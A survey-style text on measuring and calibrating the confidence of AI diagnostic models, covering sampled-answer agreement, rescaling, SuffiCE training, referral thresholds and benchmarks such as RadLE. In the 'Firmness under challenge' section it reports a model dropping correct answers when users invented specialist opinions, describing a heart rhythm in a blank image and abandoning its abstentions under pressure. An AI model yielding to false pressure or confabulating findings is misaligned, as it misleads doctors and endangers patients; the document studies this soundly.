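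The score can also be falsely reassuring. Earlier studies found that 99% of patients with appendicitis score at least 5, so doctors use a score of 4 or less to rule it out. Celik and colleagues tested this in 761 patients who had a CT scan for abdominal pain and the blood results the score needs. Of the 178 who had appendicitis, 57 scored 4 or less, compared with about 2 expected from the earlier figure. This is probably because the earlier studies mostly covered patients whose doctors already suspected appendicitis, while these patients had scans for many reasons. Celik and colleagues reconstructed the scores from old records at one hospital, but they scored the examination generously, which would tend to make the number of missed cases too low.

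A false test result can complete a score just as a true one can. If the laboratory swapped the blood sample of the patient whose score could range from 4 to 7, both blood findings could come back abnormal and bring her score to exactly 7. A completeness rule that flagged the diagnosis before the test would then no longer flag it.

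## Measuring weakness from the model's own behaviour

A model's behaviour can signal weak evidence even for diseases that have no point score or agreed criteria. The model may change its answer when given the same record again, or its token probabilities may favour asking for another test. But these signals reflect the model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the evidence is weak.

### Agreement among sampled answers

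When answers are free text, the share of repeated runs that agree will be too low unless different wordings of the same diagnosis are counted as one. Suppose ten runs on a patient with chest pain give "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" three times, "acute MI" once and "pulmonary embolism" twice. The first three are names for the same condition, so eight of the ten runs agree, but counting only identical wordings would put agreement at four out of ten.

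Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread in meaning rather than in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it as a general way to catch false statements by language models. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing and takes the share *p* of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

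For the patient with chest pain, the four wordings have an entropy of 1.85 bits. The two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, have an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all ten answers meant the same disease, the entropy of the meanings would be 0.

Two answers usually go into the same group only if each implies the other. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applies this rule to 15 answers per question from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with each model grouping its own answers. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) groups answers using a separate test of implication and sends a case for extra review if its entropy exceeds a set limit.

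An entropy of 0 can be an artefact of the set-up. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes 500 runs on a patient with ischaemic heart disease. The researchers fixed the diagnosis of an agent that used Mistral Large and let only its wording vary. The agent gave three different wordings, with an entropy of 1.145 bits, and grouping the answers by clinical category reduced this to 0. That result shows that the grouping worked, but it does not show that the agent was certain.

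Even a fair test of agreement misses some errors. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake the model repeats every time. Agreement can also overstate the probability of a correct diagnosis, as it did in the 10 to 0 vote by doctors who were each only 70% sure.

### A hybrid score on ultrasound cases

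Han and colleagues tested whether agreement works better when combined with stated confidence, using the hybrid score described earlier, which multiplies the two. The table gives the results for 20 runs on each of their 94 ultrasound cases. Accuracy is measured on the most common answer, and ECE is expected calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, share of runs | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, share of runs | ECE, hybrid |
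|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.172 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.436 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

The hybrid did best on both measures for every model in this comparison, but its advantage in ranking was small. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the hybrid's AUROC runs from 0.731 to 0.920, which includes the 0.790 for the share of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence stated in the first run alone had an AUROC of 0.706, higher than the hybrid's, and took a twentieth of the computation. For Gemini 3 Pro, however, first-run confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.532.

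Han and colleagues emphasize that only the hybrid ranked answers significantly better than chance in all four models. This result depends on GPT-4o, for which the hybrid scored 0.629 (p = 0.04) and the first stated confidence scored 0.597 (p = 0.07). With 94 cases, a gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also devised the hybrid after collecting the data, and they call for tests on other cases.

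The lower calibration error is partly a result of arithmetic. The score is the model's stated confidence multiplied by the fraction of runs in which it repeats its answer, so it can never exceed the stated confidence. A model that states 90% and repeats its answer in 90% of runs gets a score of 81%. Lowering the numbers improves the calibration of an overconfident model even if the new numbers carry no more information, but it would worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

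Sampling is also slow. One run of GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, and 20 runs took 29 minutes. A hospital could run them in parallel but would still pay for each one. About ten runs gave stable results.

Gemini 3 Pro got 70 cases right on its first attempt and 68 when 20 runs voted on the answer. Han and colleagues suggest that its errors tended to repeat across runs, so voting would correct few of them.

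### Why rescaling cannot reorder cases

Platt scaling, which corrects a model's confidence using cases with known answers, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × raw confidence + b))

Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature *T*. For a single confidence figure, it raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which a temperature of 2 reduces to 3 to 1, or 75%. The same temperature reduces 99% to 91% and 60% to 55%.

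Such corrections can remove most of the average error. In the study by Byun and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions about medical images. Changing the prompt helped much less. Asking the models to reason step by step made their output 20 to 50 times longer, with little or no benefit to calibration.

Rescaling doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. Suppose a model gives a wrong diagnosis with 95% confidence and a right one with 80%. Rescaling might lower these to 70% and 55%, but the wrong diagnosis would always have the higher confidence. A doctor who has time to review only the least certain half of the cases would review the same patients before and after rescaling.

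Temperature scaling can, however, change how cases rank by top probability when there are three or more options. Suppose one case has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the second case now ranks higher. This reordering depends only on how the model's existing probabilities are spread across the options, and adds no information about the patient.

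Better ranking generally needs a second signal. Byun and colleagues used a score for how likely an answer is to lack support in the image. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, and the score compares the meanings of the two sets of answers. They then fitted a curve to both numbers:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × confidence + b × image score + d))

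With invented values of a = 4, b = −3 and d = −1, an answer with 95% confidence and a bad image score of 0.8 falls to 60%. An answer with 80% confidence and a good image score of 0.1 rises to 87%, so it now ranks above the first.

Adding the image score to stated confidence raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight models, and by 0.073 on open-ended questions. On those questions, it raised InternVL3-8B's AUROC from 0.614 to 0.742. Semantic entropy alone did about as well for this model (0.751) but worse for the similar-sized Qwen3-VL-8B (0.666, compared with 0.771 for stated confidence plus the image score). On yes-or-no and similar questions, the image score helped inconsistently, and semantic entropy ranked answers only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.530 to 0.606.

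The correction needed few labelled cases. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 25, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200. But the researchers fitted and tested it on questions with their images included, so the fitting doesn't show how far the model's confidence should fall when a finding disappears from the record.

### Training confidence on many evidence states

SuffiCE, a training method from Li and colleagues, teaches a model this directly by showing it the same patient with different subsets of the findings. They took 200 emergency admissions from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, with 50 patients for each of four abdominal diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. They split each record into the history, the physical examination, the imaging reports and the other tests. From each record they built an average of six evidence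 states, each containing the history and a different selection of the other parts. They did the same with 209 cases based on US medical licensing exams.

The model answered ten times in each state, and its success rate became the training target. It chose among the four diseases for the hospital patients and could name any diagnosis for the exam cases.

The model's confidence was again the probability it assigned to answering rather than seeking more information. Before the model produced a diagnosis, Li and colleagues gave it a choice between the letters A (answer now) and S (seek more), then divided the probability it assigned to A by the combined probability of A and S.

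Training adjusts a copy of the model to reduce a loss that depends on the confidence *c* and the success rate *s*:

loss = −s × ln c − (1 − s) × ln(1 − c)

If the model got 4 of its 10 answers right, the loss is 2.77 at 99% confidence and 0.67 at 40%, the lowest possible value. The model therefore does best when its confidence matches its success rate. Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared gap between confidence and success is at most half the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. This limit covers both parts of the error, the average for each patient and the changes between evidence states.

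After training, assessing a new record takes only one short run of the copy and doesn't require a list of expected symptoms, as MedConf does. The table shows the results for Kimi K2.6 on patients not used in training. The Brier score here compares confidence with the success rate over ten answers, not with a single outcome. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence follow changes in the success rate as evidence arrives.

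| Cases and measure | Before training | Stated confidence | Platt scaling | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Brier score | 0.219 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Hospital, AUROC | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Hospital, change correlation | 0.320 | 0.247 | 0.296 | 0.474 |
| Exam, Brier score | 0.223 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| Exam, AUROC | 0.707 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.795 |
| Exam, change correlation | 0.413 | 0.374 | 0.438 | 0.467 |

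The fall in the hospital Brier score, from 0.219 to 0.105, makes the improvement look larger than it is because the untrained confidence was far too low. Kimi K2.6 was right 82% of the time on these patients, so giving every patient a confidence of 82% would score no worse than 0.148, which is already better than the untrained score. Platt scaling alone achieved 83% of the fall by correcting the overall level of confidence.

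The gain in ranking is more impressive. SuffiCE raised the hospital AUROC to 0.844, while Platt scaling left it at 0.686 because it rescales confidence scores without changing their order. SuffiCE's training therefore made the model's confidence better at separating the patients and findings it got right from those it got wrong.

Evidence sensitivity improved less. A correlation of 0.474 means changes in confidence account for only about 22% of the variation in changes in success. On the exam cases, SuffiCE's correlation was 0.03 higher than Platt scaling's, a gap smaller than the typical variation between repeated training runs (0.06). On the hospital cases, the change in SuffiCE's confidence differed from the change in success by 19 points on average, about the same as for the model's stated confidence (18 points).

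In the hospital task, Kimi K2.6's success differed by no more than 10 points for about three-quarters of the pairs of evidence states, so there was little difference to detect. All the patients had one of four diseases and the model had a list of them, so the history was often enough to identify the disease. An emergency department has no such list, and a scan or blood test would probably make more difference there.

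Qwen3.5-9B, an overconfident model, also benefited. Its Brier score on the exam cases fell from 0.268 to 0.107, and Platt scaling alone again accounted for 83% of the drop. For the baby with Hirschsprung disease, SuffiCE gave 50% confidence with the history alone, 51% with the X-ray added and 97% once the record included the biopsy. Across the five evidence states for this case, the mean squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.02. But 50% was still far too high for the history alone, when the model was right in only 2 of 10 attempts, and adding the X-ray doubled its success rate but raised its confidence by only one percentage point.

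Li and colleagues also used general-knowledge questions to test whether confidence responds to the content of the evidence or only to its amount. One question was, in roundabout terms, when the Dutch first reached New Zealand, and answering it required three facts from separate paragraphs. Given only the two paragraphs that identified the Dutch and New Zealand but not the date, Qwen3.5-9B failed all ten times. Its confidence was 98% before training and 16% after. With the third paragraph, which gave the date, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and its confidence was 96% before training and 34% after.

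The level of confidence does not carry over well between kinds of cases. After training on the hospital patients, Qwen3.5-9B remained too confident on the exam cases, which are harder for it. After training on the exam cases, it was too cautious with the hospital patients, and its Brier score there was worse than without training (0.167 compared with 0.124). Its ranking improved in both directions. A hospital that adopted such a system would probably need to rescale the system's confidence using local cases, and rescaling is well suited to correcting this error.

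One model can also learn to predict how often another will succeed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Kimi K2.6's success rates, and Qwen then predicted those rates at least as accurately, by Brier score, as Kimi did after its own training. This method needs only graded answers from the model being predicted, so in principle it would work for commercial models whose internals are closed.

The experiments used evidence states prepared in advance, not consultations in which the model chose its own tests. Li and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they have not tried SuffiCE in patient care.

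### Firmness under challenge

Instead of repeating a question, a user can dispute the answer. If a model gave up unsupported answers more easily than supported ones, a doctor could test any diagnosis by asking "are you sure?". *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 60 questions from Italy's state exam for doctors, each with an image such as a heart tracing, a CT scan or a photograph of skin.

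The researchers put each question to a leading vision-language model twice, once with the real image and once with a white rectangle of the same size. The instructions allowed the model to abstain if it could not interpret the image. After its first answer, they challenged it ten times in a row. One kind of challenge only expressed doubt: "Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully." In the other kind, they told the model that three specialists had reviewed the case and agreed on a specific different answer.

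| First challenge | Answers changed, real image | Answers changed, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of doubt | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Invented specialists | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model was no less likely to change its answers under challenge when it had the image. When the challenge only expressed doubt, the model changed its answers slightly more often with the image than without it, though the difference could be chance. When the challenge used invented specialists, the model changed nearly every answer, so any effect of the image would have been hard to detect. A second model changed its answers much less often, but at about the same rate with the image (34%) as without it (37%).

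Over the ten rounds, the model changed its answer 1.9 times on average when it faced the invented specialists, because it switched to the answer they favoured and then mostly stayed there. Under repeated doubt it changed 7.4 times. In one case with a blank image, the model first wrote that it could see no heart tracing. When asked if it was sure, it described an irregular rhythm. Two rounds later it wrote that it might have tried to see something that was not there, and then gave yet another answer.

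The model's comments were no more reliable as a guide. With the blank image, it noted the problem on 35 of the 60 questions but still answered 29 of those. Felizzi and colleagues call these answers confident, meaning that the model committed to an option. They did not record a probability, and at least one answer came with a warning that the model would need to see the image. The model abandoned all of its few abstentions under pressure.

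Felizzi and colleagues also warn that challenging a model does harm, because 99 of the 100 changed answers they analysed went from right to wrong. However, those answers came from 38 questions they had selected because the model normally got them right, so almost any change had to be for the worse. The result shows that the model readily abandons right answers, but not that challenging it would do more harm than good on an ordinary mix of cases.

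Firmness may help show which questions are hard for a model, even though it doesn't show whether the model used the image. Under repeated doubt, the model changed its answer six or seven times on the questions it could answer from the text, and nearly ten times on those it got wrong with or without the image. The pattern was the same for real and blank images. Both groups are small, and the second has only seven questions.

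### When a good guess counts as sufficient evidence

The model answered 37 of those 38 questions correctly with a blank image. The text alone was therefore sufficient by Li and colleagues' definition, and a confidence of about 97% would have been well calibrated. Many doctors would object that a diagnosis from a heart tracing is not well supported if the model never saw the tracing, but a measure based on success does not distinguish a good guess from a correct reading.

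Li and colleagues count what the model learned in training as well as the evidence in the case, because the decision to answer depends on the chance of being right. A doctor who hears about a painful rash in a band on one side of the chest, for example, can often diagnose shingles confidently without a laboratory test. A rule that required every relevant finding would reject many correct diagnoses.

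The reply holds for calibration, but a model can be calibrated and still ignore decisive evidence. Suppose 100 patients have the same cough and the same history, and 90 have pneumonia while 10 have lung cancer. A chest scan would distinguish the two diseases in every patient. A model that ignores the scan and always answers pneumonia with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, with or without the scan. It meets both criteria for evidence-state calibration, because neither its success rate nor its confidence changes, yet it misses every cancer. Its success rate measures only what this model can do with the evidence, which may be less than a better reader could do.

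The success rate also applies only to cases like those it was measured on. For example, GPT-5 beat chance on the image-essential questions without the image only because the answer options contained clues. Confidence trained on such questions would be based partly on those clues, so it would be too high for patients whose records don't contain them.

A doctor can also count the same evidence twice when she combines the model's answer with her own judgement, even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the history gives her an 80% probability of pneumonia, and a model that has supposedly read the X-ray agrees. If she treats its answer as an independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, her probability rises to 94%. But if the model worked only from the same history, its agreement adds no evidence and her probability should stay at 80%.

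Researchers can test separately whether confidence depends on the image. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a real one for which the same question has a different answer. For the cases in which the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, they counted how often confidence was higher for the original image, with ties counted as half. A result of 50% means confidence did not depend on the image.

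For two small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, stated confidence scored 52% and 50%, partly because the models reported near-maximum confidence in nearly every answer, whatever the image showed. Xie and colleagues trained a separate program, DualRead, to estimate confidence from the models' internal activity just before and after the answer. It scored 78% and 82%.

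On six other sets of medical images, DualRead's scores fell to 62% and 63%. On the dataset used for training, it ranked right answers above wrong ones better than agreement among eight sampled answers did (AUROC 0.952 compared with 0.831 for one of the models). On one of the other datasets, agreement among sampled answers worked better for that model (0.765 compared with 0.728). The study covers only short answers from models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

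This test doesn't settle the objection, because it includes only cases in which the wrong image makes the model fail, and in those cases a confidence based on success should fall too. The dispute concerns cases in which the model does equally well without the image. For those, it would help to also report the difference in success with and without the image. For GPT-5, this was 4 points on the *JAMA* questions and 29 on the image-essential ones. A doctor who saw "83% likely to be right" beside "the image adds 4 points" would know that she was mostly getting a second opinion on the text she had already read.

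## Deciding whether to answer, ask or refer

A doctor who reads that an answer is 83% likely to be right still has to decide whether to act on it. Developers can also build that decision into the software, so that it answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise refers the case to a person. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian et al., 2026) credits this idea to Chow's "reject option", which formalized the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

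### The threshold for answering

Suppose that a right diagnosis gains 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and a referral scores 0. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is greater than 0, and answering therefore beats referring, when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good, *L* is 4 and the threshold is 80%. Among 100 patients for whom the system is 80% likely to be right, 80 right answers gain 80 points and 20 wrong ones lose 80. At 70%, the system would gain 70 points and lose 120. The threshold is 50% if *L* is 1 and 95% if *L* is 19. Missing meningitis is much worse than giving a harmless rash the wrong name, so one threshold is unlikely to suit every diagnosis.

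Overconfidence leads to bad decisions under this rule. A system that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time passes the 80% threshold, so it answers and loses an average of half a point per patient. It would have scored 0 by referring them all.

Referral rarely scores exactly 0, because doctors also make mistakes and their time has a cost. If the doctor is right with probability *q* and each referral costs *c* points, the system should answer when

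p > q − c ÷ (1 + L)

When there is no penalty for referral, the system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than the doctor. The threshold is again 80% if the doctor is right 90% of the time, each referral loses half a point, and *L* is 4.

On hard cases, *q* can be low. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew report for the news site Ynet, describes an Israeli study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident. A system with a 50% chance of being right would do better, but with *L* at 4 it would still lose an average of 1.5 points per patient, so neither the system nor the professionals should settle on a diagnosis without more evidence.

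### When another test is worth its cost

The patient with a positive celiac antibody test and heavy periods had a 50% probability of celiac disease. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a biopsy is positive in 90% of such patients who have the disease and negative in 90% of those who don't. Among 100 patients like her, following the biopsy result gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which score 90 − 40 = 50 points, or 0.5 per patient. Answering without the biopsy would lose 1.5 points per patient, and referral would score 0. The biopsy is worth ordering if its discomfort, delay and expense together count for less than half a point.

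A weaker test, right 70% of the time in each direction, would leave the system 70% sure of one answer or the other. That is below the threshold, so the system would refer the patient whatever the result, and the test alone would be worthless. But two independent tests of this kind would raise the probability to 84% if they agreed. Out of 100 patients, both tests would be right in 49, both would be wrong in 9, and they would disagree in the other 42, for a score of 49 − 36 = 13 points. A system that judges tests one at a time would not find this benefit.

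What a diagnostic system should ask for depends on what is wrong with the evidence. It should ask for a new scan if the image is blurred, or for someone to check which patient the scan belongs to if the image and text don't match. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* adds clarification as a third choice for vision-language models. The paper tested four models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs after degrading the image, garbling the text or pairing an image with the wrong text. The models gave confident wrong answers under these conditions.

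### Seven ways to decide which answers to trust

*Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares seven confidence measures by how much work each would let a system do alone. The comparison uses five open models and three sets of questions about medical images: SLAKE (radiology and anatomy), GMAI-MMBench (a broad range of clinical images) and PATH-VQA (pathology). Three of the measures, P(True), Self-Probing and Prompt Ensemble, ask the model to assess its own answer. The other four are small programs that estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. The researchers trained these programs only on everyday photographs, so the medical images were new to them. One of the programs, BICR, learned to lower its confidence when the image was blacked out.

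The table shows the largest share of questions that each measure could pass as safe while keeping errors among them to 20% or less.

| Confidence measure | AUROC, radiology | ECE, radiology | Automated, radiology | Automated, broad imaging | Automated, pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 29.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-Probing | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Ensemble | 0.63 | 0.15 | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
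| SAPLMA | 0.63 | 0.13 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| CCPS | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 0.67 | 0.03 | 23.8% | 0% | 1.3% |
| BICR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 34.6% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Perfect ranking | 1 | – | 76.1% | 59.0% | 49.4% |

The last row shows the largest share of questions that could be automated at 80% accuracy, given how many the models answered correctly. In radiology they answered 60.9% correctly, so a perfect ranking could accept all of those and then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the accepted total, which gives 76.1% (60.9 ÷ 0.8). In pathology, where accuracy was 39.5%, a perfect ranking could still have automated almost half of the questions, but almost none of these could be automated using the confidence measures.

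Neither AUROC nor calibration error predicts how many questions a method could automate. P(True) and Self-Probing have the same AUROC in radiology, but P(True) could automate 29.5% of the questions and Self-Probing none. SAPLMA has a lower calibration error than BICR but could automate only a sixteenth as many questions. AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while automation depends only on the answers with the highest confidence. It is also easy to reduce calibration error without increasing automation. On the broad set of images, temperature scaling reduced P(True)'s error from 0.32 to about the level of the trained programs, but P(True) could still automate essentially none of the questions.

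Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute BICR's advantage to how rarely it makes confident errors. P(True) gave more than 80% confidence to 41–45% of its wrong answers, compared with 1–4% for BICR. These figures exaggerate the difference, because rescaling P(True) would reduce its share of confident errors without changing which cases it accepts first. The error rate among the most confident tenth of answers is a fairer comparison, because such rescaling doesn't change it. That rate was 10.0% for P(True) and 9.2% for BICR in radiology, and 29.2% and 25.2% on the broad set.

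A 20% error limit is looser than the 80% threshold because it applies to the average of the accepted cases rather than to each one. Out of 1,000 radiology questions, BICR would accept 346 and get about 69 of them wrong. With *L* at 4, the 277 right answers would gain 277 points and the 69 wrong ones would lose 276. The hospital would do no better than by referring everything, apart from the doctors' time saved, because the accepted set includes questions well below 80%, whose losses cancel the gains from the safer ones. With a 10% limit, BICR would accept 121 questions and get about 12 wrong, for a gain of about 61 points.

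Many of the questions are simpler than a radiologist's diagnoses, so the 34.6% doesn't mean that a system could take over a third of those diagnoses. The models were accurate enough to automate every question about what type of scan an image was, but none of the questions about whether it showed an abnormality. All five models are fairly small (up to 27 billion parameters), and GPT-5 mini judged their answers without a separate check by clinicians on these datasets. More accurate models would raise the maximum share of questions that could be automated. Their confidence might also be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, since the ranking tended to be best where the models were most accurate.

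### Stated confidence on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence is high enough. They used eight open models to classify single slices from brain MRI scans by whether they showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The set included 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers.

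For the glioma patients, no confidence threshold could bring the error rate of any model's accepted answers down to 5% or less, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep its answers for 24.4% of the slices, and the other models for at most 2.5%.

Gemma's confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. Its confidence averaged 97% for "tumour" answers, whether right or wrong, and 90.5% for "no tumour" answers. Its accuracy figures imply that about 83% of its "tumour" answers were right for the glioma patients. For the healthy volunteers, it labelled almost half of the slices "tumour", and all of these counted as wrong. A confidence threshold between 90.5% and 97% would therefore accept mostly right answers in a cancer clinic and only wrong ones in healthy people.

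Testing on healthy people alone can be just as misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the 20% limit on the volunteers without referring anyone, because it seldom reported a tumour. In the glioma patients, it detected a tumour in only 4% of the slices that had one. The error rates may differ in clinical practice, because radiologists look at whole scans rather than single slices, and the reference labels counted changes caused by treatment as well as tumour. A hospital using such a rule would still need to test it on its own mix of patients.

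### A benchmark with an "I don't know" option

RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam") includes abstention in its score. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each answer came with a confidence rating from 0 to 4, and the models could say "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

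The ranking depended on what the lab measured. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to that of the radiologists, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on an index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a person. Open models and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Accuracy had risen quickly since the first version of the test, which had 50 difficult cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 83% for radiologists, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5, the previous best model.

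According to The Decoder, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses a matching number, and "I don't know" scores 0. Suppose that gains and losses also match at the lower levels of confidence, with *g* points at stake. The average score for an answer is then

p × g − (1 − p) × g = (2p − 1) × g

If the probability of being right, *p*, is above 50%, the expected score grows with the stated confidence, *g*, so a model does best by giving full confidence whether *p* is 51% or 99%. If *p* is below 50%, it does best by answering "I don't know". The score therefore tests whether a model distinguishes cases where *p* is above 50% from those where it is below, and it penalizes intermediate ratings even when they are accurate.

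A scoring rule based on the Brier score would reward them. The table compares the two rules for an answer that is 60% likely to be right. The matched points are invented. The Brier-based points are 10 − 40 × (outcome − confidence)², so 50% confidence always scores 0.

| Confidence claimed | Matched points, right / wrong | Average score | Brier-based points, right / wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
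| 60% | +4 / −4 | 0.8 | +3.6 / −4.4 | 0.4 |
| 80% | +7 / −7 | 1.4 | +8.4 / −15.6 | −1.2 |
| 100% | +10 / −10 | 2.0 | +10 / −30 | −6.0 |

A benchmark that deducts as many points for a wrong diagnosis as it awards for a right one implies that a wrong diagnosis does only as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm, a model that is 60% sure should refer the case, although the benchmark would reward it for answering.

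Models that behave very differently can get the same total score. If a fully confident answer gains 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that got 138 cases right and 62 wrong, all with full confidence, would score 760. So would a model that got 76 right with full confidence and said "I don't know" to the other 124. The second model would need much more help from radiologists but would never mislead them. The lab has announced a paper analysing the errors.

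### Putting uncertainty into words

Doctors usually express confidence in words rather than percentages, and the choice of word can determine the patient's care. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* gives the example of an X-ray report, where "possible" pneumonia may lead a doctor to order a CT scan, while "likely" pneumonia may lead her to start antibiotics immediately.

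Peiqi Wang of MIT and colleagues developed a way to check whether the phrases radiologists use to express certainty are calibrated. They treat each phrase as a range of probabilities, drawn from earlier surveys of radiologists. "Consistent with" mostly means 90–100%, whereas "may represent" covers a wide range centred on 50%. The researchers then compare these ranges with how often patients had the condition. Radiologists were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection.

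The method also suggests replacement phrases. For instance, radiologists might become better calibrated if they wrote that pneumonia was "likely present" whenever they would have written "present". Like rescaling a percentage, this substitution corrects the average confidence but doesn't help distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

Even a well-calibrated phrase can be too vague for a decision. If doctors take "likely" to mean anything from 65% to 90%, two of them may read the same report and disagree about whether the probability exceeds an 80% threshold. A system could avoid this by also giving a calibrated percentage.

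Wang and colleagues tested the method on existing chest X-ray reports and on language models. Wang says language models' frequent use of words like "certainly" discourages people from checking their answers. The team has not yet studied whether radiologists would accept the method's suggestions or could change their habits. Diagnostic software that reads radiology reports also has to interpret what the reports leave out. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, which maps common hedging phrases to probabilities, notes that a finding missing from a report may be absent in the patient or may have been omitted for brevity.

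### Flagging confidence that exceeds the evidence

An international group led by MIT has proposed that diagnostic systems check their own confidence before they advise a doctor. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes modules that developers could add to existing systems. One computes an "Epistemic Virtue Score", which is meant to keep confidence in line with the uncertainty and complexity of the case. If confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system pauses and flags the mismatch. It then requests a specific test or part of the patient's history, or recommends a specialist.

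For the patient with the swollen leg, such a system would flag its 90% confidence in a clot and request a scan. It would need a separate estimate of how much confidence the evidence supports, and getting that estimate is the main difficulty. A list of required findings could provide the estimate for some diseases, and a model trained like SuffiCE on different versions of a patient's record could provide a rough one for others. Neither method would detect that a blood sample had been swapped.

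The article describes a proposed design and gives no results from patient care. The group was still working on adding the framework to systems based on the MIMIC hospital database and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health. The system also has to keep a flag when questioned, unlike the model in the Italian exam experiment, which abandoned its abstentions when challenged.

### Training confidence and the cost of caution

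Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence by penalizing it with a Brier-style loss. This loss, like SuffiCE's, is lowest on average when the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. Rewarding accuracy alone gives the model no incentive to be calibrated, because the reward does not depend on the stated confidence.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, used a loss of this kind to train two models that answer questions about medical images, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL. A second term in the loss discourages the models from clustering their confidence at the extremes. The other calibration methods they tried mostly gave every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy, which produces a low ECE but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Their method separated the two better but had a slightly higher ECE.

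*Just how sure are you?* also reports results when the models make a recommendation only if their confidence is high enough. On one dataset, MedGemma made recommendations in about 74 of every 100 cases and got 71 right and 3 wrong. Qwen2-VL made them in about 47 and got 45 right. With *L* at 4, MedGemma scores 59 points and Qwen2-VL about 33, although they made about the same number of mistakes.

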